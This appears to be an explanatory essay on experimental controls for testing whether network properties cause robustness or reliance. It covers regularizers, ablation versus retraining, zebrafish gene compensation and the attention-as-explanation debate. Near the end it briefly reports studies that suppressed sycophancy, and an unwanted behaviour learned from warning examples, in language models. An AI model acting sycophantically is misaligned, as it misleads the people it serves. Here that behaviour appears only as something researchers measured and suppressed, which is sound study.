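The gain doesn't require losing clean accuracy. In an image transformer, the diffusion targets raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8% and accuracy under the first attack from 0.9% to 61.0%. The benefit was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 2.4% to 25.2% under the first attack and from zero to 5.5% under the second. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) calls that improvement small.

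This is much stronger evidence than the correlation. These networks were never adversarially trained, so adversarial training can't have caused both the gradients and the robustness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that the link runs in both directions.

### Does the meaning of the gradients matter?

Ganz and colleagues showed that this loss makes networks robust. It is less clear that the gradients' visual meaning is responsible. Most of the gain came even from the crudest target, a single arbitrary image per class. If r_y is that image, the target is r_y − x, which is exactly the gradient of

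$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - r_y \rVert^2$$

The loss therefore pushes the network towards comparing each picture with one template per class. Such a classifier has smooth boundaries between classes, which may be harder to exploit whether or not the templates mean anything. Ganz and colleagues compared several meaningful targets but no meaningless one. Replacing each r_y with a fixed image of random noise would test this. If robustness rose as much, the templates' visual meaning would not be needed for the gain.

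Aligned gradients also don't guarantee robustness. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding the same function to every score changes all the gradients but none of the predictions. For instance, adding −K‖x‖²/2 adds −Kx to every gradient, so for large K the gradients all point along −x. If x is (2, 0) and the template is (0, 1), the target is (−2, 1), and its cosine with −x is 0.89. A completely vulnerable network could therefore come close to minimizing the loss.

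Ganz and colleagues' networks did become robust, so the networks can't have relied on this trick alone. The manipulation check would also have revealed it. The researchers altered images to raise the probability of a class, which the added function doesn't affect, and looked for features of that class in the altered images. But they judged the images by eye. The procedure is also itself a large attack, so the check isn't independent of the outcome, robustness.

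They also found that larger values of λ produced both more recognisable features and more robustness. That would happen if the gradients mattered, but also if a side effect grew with λ. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that alignment peaks in moderately robust networks and declines in excessively robust ones, so the two don't always increase together.

### A spectrum of activity borrowed from mice

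A regularizer may also change its target as planned and affect robustness in one network but not in another. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) starts from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. If you rank the directions in which the neurons' joint activity varies, from most variable to least, the variance along the n-th direction is roughly proportional to 1/n. One theory is that the variances shrink slowly enough for the activity to represent detail, but fast enough that tiny changes in an image don't cause large changes in activity.

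Nassar and colleagues imposed this spectrum on networks that classify handwritten digits. For each direction from the tenth onwards, with variance v_n and target t_n proportional to 1/n, the regularizer adds

$$\left(\frac{v_n}{t_n} - 1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_n}{t_n} - 1\right)$$

The regularizer mainly penalizes spectra that decay too slowly, because a variance at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds only 0.25.

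In a network with one hidden layer, the spectrum came close to 1/n and robustness to attack rose substantially. In networks with three hidden layers, regularizing only the last hidden layer made a convolutional network more robust but not a fully connected one. Regularizing every layer made both more robust, though the convolutional network gained about as much as it did from regularizing the last layer alone.

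The fully connected network shows that a 1/n spectrum in the last layer isn't sufficient for robustness. The spectrum isn't necessary either, because networks trained to have short input gradients resisted attacks better without it.

It remains uncertain whether the 1/n spectrum is beneficial. When Nassar and colleagues regularized every layer, the earlier layers moved only part of the way towards 1/n, so the gain may have come from another effect of the regularizer. They also used only 1/n as a target. Imposing 1/n² or 1/√n with the same regularizer would show whether any steady decline produces the same gain. Their main figures show the best of three regularization strengths, with three seeds each.

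### When random targets work too

Neither the gradient nor the spectrum experiments included a meaningless version of the target as a control, though such controls have been revealing in other studies. Some models that answer questions about pictures are trained on people's judgements of which regions matter for each answer. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) replaced those judgements with random scores. Accuracy still improved, even when the scores changed with every pass through the data, so the improvement can't have come from looking at the right regions.

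Random versions can also support the original explanation. *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) trained a network to match the similarities between images in an animal's visual cortex, as estimated by a model of the recordings. Training on shuffled similarities gave some robustness to noise, but less than training on the real ones. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), training on real and shuffled recordings from monkeys gave accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, but the real recordings gave more robustness to attack. The content of the recordings therefore seemed to matter for robustness but not for accuracy. However, the two versions used different regularization strengths, which leaves some doubt about the robustness result.

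### Seven controls

Each of these controls rules out a different explanation for a change in performance:

1. A sham regularizer acts on something unrelated to the property. If it works as well, the benefit comes from regularization in general. It should be equally strong, which doesn't mean using the same λ, because penalties differ in scale. Researchers can match the size of the weight updates that the two penalties cause.
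2. A random version keeps the form of the intervention but removes its meaning, as when Şahin and colleagues left randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. It rules out effects of the form alone.
3. Matched accuracy or compute rules out the explanation that one network is simply better or has had more training. Matching can also hide a real benefit if the property works by improving the thing matched, as may have happened when Nai and colleagues compared codes of equal informativeness.
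4. Several strengths rule out a result that depends on one fortunate setting, but not side effects that grow with strength.
5. Training in both directions rules out a side effect that is the same whichever way the property moves.
6. A second way of changing the property rules out side effects peculiar to one method. The edge maps did this for shape bias. The AugMix result on selectivity and robustness still needs such a test.
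7. An independent manipulation check rules out the possibility that only the score used in training changed.

### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose some image classifiers arrange classes in a human-like way, with dogs near wolves and lorries near buses, and these classifiers also cope better with corrupted images. A team wants to know whether the arrangement causes the robustness.

It collects people's ratings of how similar the classes are, then adds a regularizer that penalises mismatches between those ratings and the distances between the classes' average activations in a hidden layer. For the manipulation check, other people pick the odd one out of three classes, and the paper measures how often the network's distances give the same answer. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

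The sham regularizer penalises large activations. The random version uses the same ratings with the class names shuffled. To train in the opposite direction, the team rewards mismatch with the real ratings. A second method drops the ratings and trains the network to name each image's broad group, such as animals or vehicles. Its control uses randomly assembled groups. The team runs every version with ten seeds, the same compute and the same number of tuning runs.

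| Training | Agreement with people | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Sham regularizer | 0.60 | 75.1% | 41.0% |
| Human ratings | 0.80 | 75.2% | 46.0% |
| Shuffled ratings | 0.50 | 74.9% | 41.5% |
| Human ratings, reversed | 0.40 | 74.8% | 40.0% |
| Human groups | 0.74 | 75.1% | 43.5% |
| Random groups | 0.56 | 75.0% | 40.8% |

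The human ratings add 6 points over the ordinary network and raise agreement by 0.20, so the naive estimate is 30 points per unit of agreement. The sham adds 1 point without changing agreement, so some of the gain comes from regularization in general.

The shuffled ratings are a better comparison, because they impose an equally detailed arrangement on the network. They also disrupt its natural one, which lowers agreement to 0.50. The team should therefore divide the difference in accuracy between the two versions by their difference in agreement:

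$$\frac{46.0 - 41.5}{0.80 - 0.50} = 15$$

The effect is half the naive estimate, so the rise in agreement from 0.60 to 0.80 accounts for 3 of the 6 points, and side effects account for the other 3.

A single comparison with the ordinary network could hide the effect of the arrangement. Reversing the ratings cut agreement by 0.20 without changing accuracy on corrupted images, but if it has the same 3-point side effect, that gain cancelled a 3-point loss from the lower agreement. Comparing the two directions with each other gives a 6-point difference in accuracy for a 0.40 difference in agreement, or 15 points per unit again. The groups also give 15 (2.7 points divided by 0.18). This match is persuasive because adding labels should have different side effects from penalising distances, though real results would rarely match so neatly.

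The team repeats the comparison between real and shuffled ratings at other strengths. At half strength, the versions differ by 2.25 points in accuracy and 0.15 in agreement, the same ratio as before. At double strength, clean accuracy falls by 4 points, so the team can't tell whether a change in robustness comes from the arrangement of the ratings or from a worse network.

If the shuffled ratings had also reached 46%, the team would have had to give up its explanation. But the human ratings might still have helped only because they captured how alike the objects look. Dogs and wolves look alike as well as being related, and shuffling the names removes both kinds of similarity. To separate the two, the team could collect a third set of ratings from people who judge only how alike blurred, unnamed pictures look. If those ratings worked just as well, the network would have benefited from an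 arrangement by appearance, and people's knowledge of what the objects are would have added nothing.

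## From the altered model to the ordinary one

Even with good controls, a retraining experiment measures networks that learned under altered training, and the ordinary network may work differently. If a penalty discourages one solution, the network can learn another that does the task about as well. Ordinary networks may therefore rely on a property even if a network trained to lack it performs well.

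Suppose both colour and outline identify the fruit in a set of photographs. An ordinary classifier learns to use colour and gets 95% right, but only 10% once a researcher removes the colour information from its activations. A second classifier, trained from the start with a penalty on colour information, learns to use outlines and also gets 95% right. The task therefore doesn't require colour, but the first classifier still relies on it.

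A network may also rely less than expected on a property that training was meant to strengthen. For example, ablating induction heads did less relative damage to the Bi-Induct models than to ordinary ones.

### Zebrafish without a gene

Geneticists have a similar problem. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis et al., 2015) reports experiments on egfl7, a gene that helps zebrafish form blood vessels. Fish with a mutation that disabled the gene looked almost normal and grew into fertile adults. But when the researchers left the gene intact and blocked production of its protein with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to the gene's messenger RNA, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects.

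To check whether the morpholino was simply toxic, the researchers injected it into the offspring of parents that each carried one mutated copy of the gene. A toxic molecule should harm mutants as often as their siblings, so about eight of the 32 embryos with defects should have been mutants, but only three were. At half the dose, one of the 42 embryos with defects was a mutant. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the protein, and something was protecting the mutants. They had more than five times the normal amount of a related protein, Emilin3a, while the morpholino-treated embryos had no significant increase. Injecting mRNA for Emilin proteins also prevented defects in many of the treated embryos.

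*Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a more direct test. Fish with a mutated bag3 gene were healthy, but the defects returned when researchers suppressed bag2, the related gene suspected of compensating for it.

Both tests could work on neural networks. If ablating a direction harms the ordinary network because it removes a property, the same ablation should do little to a network trained without that property. If the network trained without the property has developed a substitute, ablating the substitute should harm that network more than the ordinary one.

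The parallel between cells and networks does not extend to what triggers compensation. *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cell responds to the breakdown of faulty mRNA rather than to the missing protein. Deleting the whole gene leaves no faulty mRNA to break down, so there is little or no compensation and the defects are worse. In a network, compensation comes from the training loss, which favours any change that reduces error, so removing a property more completely would not stop the compensation.

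The timing of removal also differs. Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino at the one-cell stage, so the treated embryos also developed with little of the protein, whereas an ablated network finishes training with the part in place. The fish results therefore show that the method of removal matters, but not that removing something late does more harm than removing it early.

Compensation is also far from universal. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* (2024), differences between mutant and morpholino-treated zebrafish often come from toxicity or effects on other genes. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) looked for this kind of compensation in wild yeast and found none. Researchers who suspect compensation in a neural network should test for it, because compensation can be used to explain away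 almost any negative result.

### Can attention weights explain a prediction?

A dispute in 2019 turned on the difference between what one trained model relies on and what another model could do instead. It concerned text classifiers of a type that came before transformers. In these models, a recurrent network reads the text and produces a hidden state h_t for each word. Attention gives each state a share α_t, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average:

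$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here θ holds the output weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest shares as the reasons for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, objected to this. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. In their experiments, the agreement was mostly weak. To test the second condition, they kept the rest of the model fixed and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" instead and gave the same prediction, so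 they considered it misleading to present "waste" as the reason.

Such alternatives exist because different attention weights can give the same total score. Suppose three words have hidden states that contribute scores of 4, 2 and 0. Attention weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a total of 2, although no word has weight in both sets. The film reviews in these experiments averaged 179 words, so there are far more ways to reach the same total.

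Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence about weak agreement but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so alternative weights are a serious challenge only if a whole model can learn to produce them across all texts. Second, attention may be one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't show that the original is wrong. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) also objects that the model never produces Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, so nobody would have used them as explanations. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their weights might be unlikely under the model. They had also conceded that a prediction might have several explanations, but they thought a model should then highlight all of them.

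Whether the alternative must be trainable depends on the question. To show that an attention pattern is unnecessary, a researcher needs a working model without it. To find out whether the ordinary model relies on the pattern, the researcher has to intervene on that model, even if this puts it in a state it would never reach on its own. An unnatural state could explain why a prediction changes, but not why it stays the same. So if shuffling the attention weights leaves a prediction unchanged, that is good evidence that the model didn't depend on which words received the most weight. Weights found by searching are weaker evidence, because the search selects for weights that preserve the prediction. In the three-word example, most other weights would change the total.

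Wiegreffe and Pinter then retrained the models. They forced one version to attend equally to every word and trained another to match the ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. The table shows F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The last column gives the score of the best model whose attention differed from the ordinary model's by at least 0.4 on average, where the maximum possible difference is 0.69.

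| Task | Ordinary | Equal attention | Different attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | not tested |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | not tested |

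By their own standard, trainable alternatives exist. The Diabetes results show why it matters which property a researcher removes. The model did worse when it had to weight all words equally, but it could match the ordinary score with a different unequal pattern. It apparently needs to favour some words, but doesn't need the ordinary model's exact weights. However, pushing its attention further from the ordinary model's, to a difference of 0.65, lowered F1 to 0.690.

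Wiegreffe and Pinter set the two news tasks aside because equal attention worked almost as well as learned attention there, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This inference is unsafe because a model trained with equal attention can compensate by learning to put the evidence for its answer into every word's hidden state. The ordinary model may still depend on attending to a few words.

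They also gave each model's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights trained to be different. The ordinary weights therefore pick out informative words. The simpler classifier can use them, but this doesn't show that the original model does.

Later work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same training method failed to produce different attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) shows how to remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the weighted average, leaving a unique remainder. In the three-word example,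 both sets of weights reduce to a third on each word, so neither original pattern showed what determined the score.

### Combining ablation with retraining

Ablation and retraining answer different questions, so their results are more informative together than alone. The table gives the most natural interpretation of each combination of results and the closest case that has been studied.

| | Suppression in training does harm | Suppression in training does little or no harm |
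|---|---|---|
| Ablation does harm | The ordinary network relies on the property, and this training found no full replacement. Case: unequal attention in diagnosing diabetes. | The ordinary network relies on the property but could have learned to do without it. Case: class selectivity in ResNet-50, if the penalty starts after the first epoch. |
| Ablation does little or no harm | The network needs the property to learn but not afterwards, or has backups for it. Case: features linked to a behaviour learned from warnings. | The property is probably unimportant for this outcome. Closest case: unequal attention in classifying news. |

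The diabetes case is the clearest because both interventions used the same kind of model and the same data. Shuffling the attention weights greatly changed the predictions for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their notes reveal the diagnosis. For news, equal attention lowered F1 by at most 0.008, and Jain and Wallace describe large effects from shuffling as exceptional across their tasks.

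Harm from ablation may only mean that the network is fragile. Suppose one unit always outputs 1, and a later unit activates when the sum of that output and a useful signal exceeds 1.5. The constant unit carries no information, but setting it to zero can keep the later unit from ever activating. Retraining would fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.5. In the selectivity case, removing random units from most of ResNet-50 did even more damage than removing selective ones, so the harm may have come from losing units, whether or not they were selective.

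An alteration may do no harm because the model has redundant parts, as when backup attention heads take over. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) offers this explanation for results from a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Switching off four features associated with the behaviour during text generation left it at 88%, but switching features off during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%.

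But redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning should have been able to use any other features that could produce the behaviour. Perhaps the model needed the chosen features to learn the behaviour, or perhaps this fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour in some other way. Switching off random features during the same fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Training on after an ablation

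Continuing to train an ablated network shows compensation as it happens. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed this in a small linear network. An encoder W turns the input into activations, a fixed projection P removes the direction that represents an unwanted feature u, and an output layer w reads the rest. If training continues, the encoder's weights for u change at the rate

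$$\frac{dW_u}{dt} = -Pw\;\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$$

where δ measures the error on each example. Just after the ablation, the output lacks the contribution of u, so the error is correlated with u and the right-hand side isn't zero. The encoder immediately starts to represent u along Pw, a direction that the output layer already reads and the projection doesn't block. In a simulation, the correlation between u and one of the activations reaching the output layer rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

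The network came to rely on the feature again without using the ablated direction, which stayed blocked. This can happen only if the feature still helps to reduce the task loss, the layers before the projection are free to change, and the projection stays fixed.

Fel and colleagues also simulated a small nonlinear network, with one seed, and repeatedly found and removed the feature's current direction. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it. When they updated the direction at intervals of 20 steps or more, a fresh ablation cut accuracy to about 0.50. This overstated how much the network relied on the feature, because the ablation also removed other useful information that had come to share its direction. When they updated the direction at intervals of ten steps or fewer, a fresh ablation left accuracy at 0.80. That is above 0.652, so the network was still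 using the feature, but in a nonlinear form that the ablation missed.

An ablated network can also relearn its old mechanism if nothing blocks it. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a language model lost its usual mechanism for a number-comparison task after training on corrupted data. Retraining on the original data for three epochs restored the mechanism, including attention heads that had dropped out of it. Recovery after further training therefore does not show that the lost part was unimportant, because a network can replace or rebuild what it lost.

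In larger models, the unwanted behaviour didn't fully return. Fel and colleagues trained the image model DINOv2 to distinguish land birds from water birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalising reliance on a fixed background direction improved this accuracy, even though the background information moved to a new direction in the network. Updating the penalised direction every 50 steps raised it further, from about 85% to 95%.

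They found something similar when they penalised reliance on a direction for sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The original direction became a slightly worse detector of sycophancy, so the representation had shifted, but the model did not become more sycophantic. These penalties are gentler than removing a direction outright, which may partly explain why the behaviour didn't return.

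### Why most of the networks are small

Most retraining experiments use small networks because every strength, control and seed needs its own training run. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that their study took about 250 runs of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on a single graphics processor. That totals 42 to 500 hours. If each run took 30 days, doing all 250 in sequence would take more than 20 years. Even within one study, Leavitt and Morcos used fewer seeds for ResNet50 than for their other networks.

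Results from small networks may not carry over to larger ones. A larger network may have more ways to compensate for suppression and more backups for ablated parts, which would make both interventions less harmful. An intervention can also change the property less at larger scale. For example, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons much less in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

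Researchers can study larger models by intervening only in post-training, the shorter stage that adapts a finished model. Fel and colleagues did this with language models of up to 32 billion parameters but leave open whether their results hold for frontier models. By post-training, though, a model has already learned most of its abilities, so intervening then can't show whether the model needed a property to acquire them. An experiment confined to post-training would have missed the harm that suppressing class selectivity early in training did to ResNet-50.
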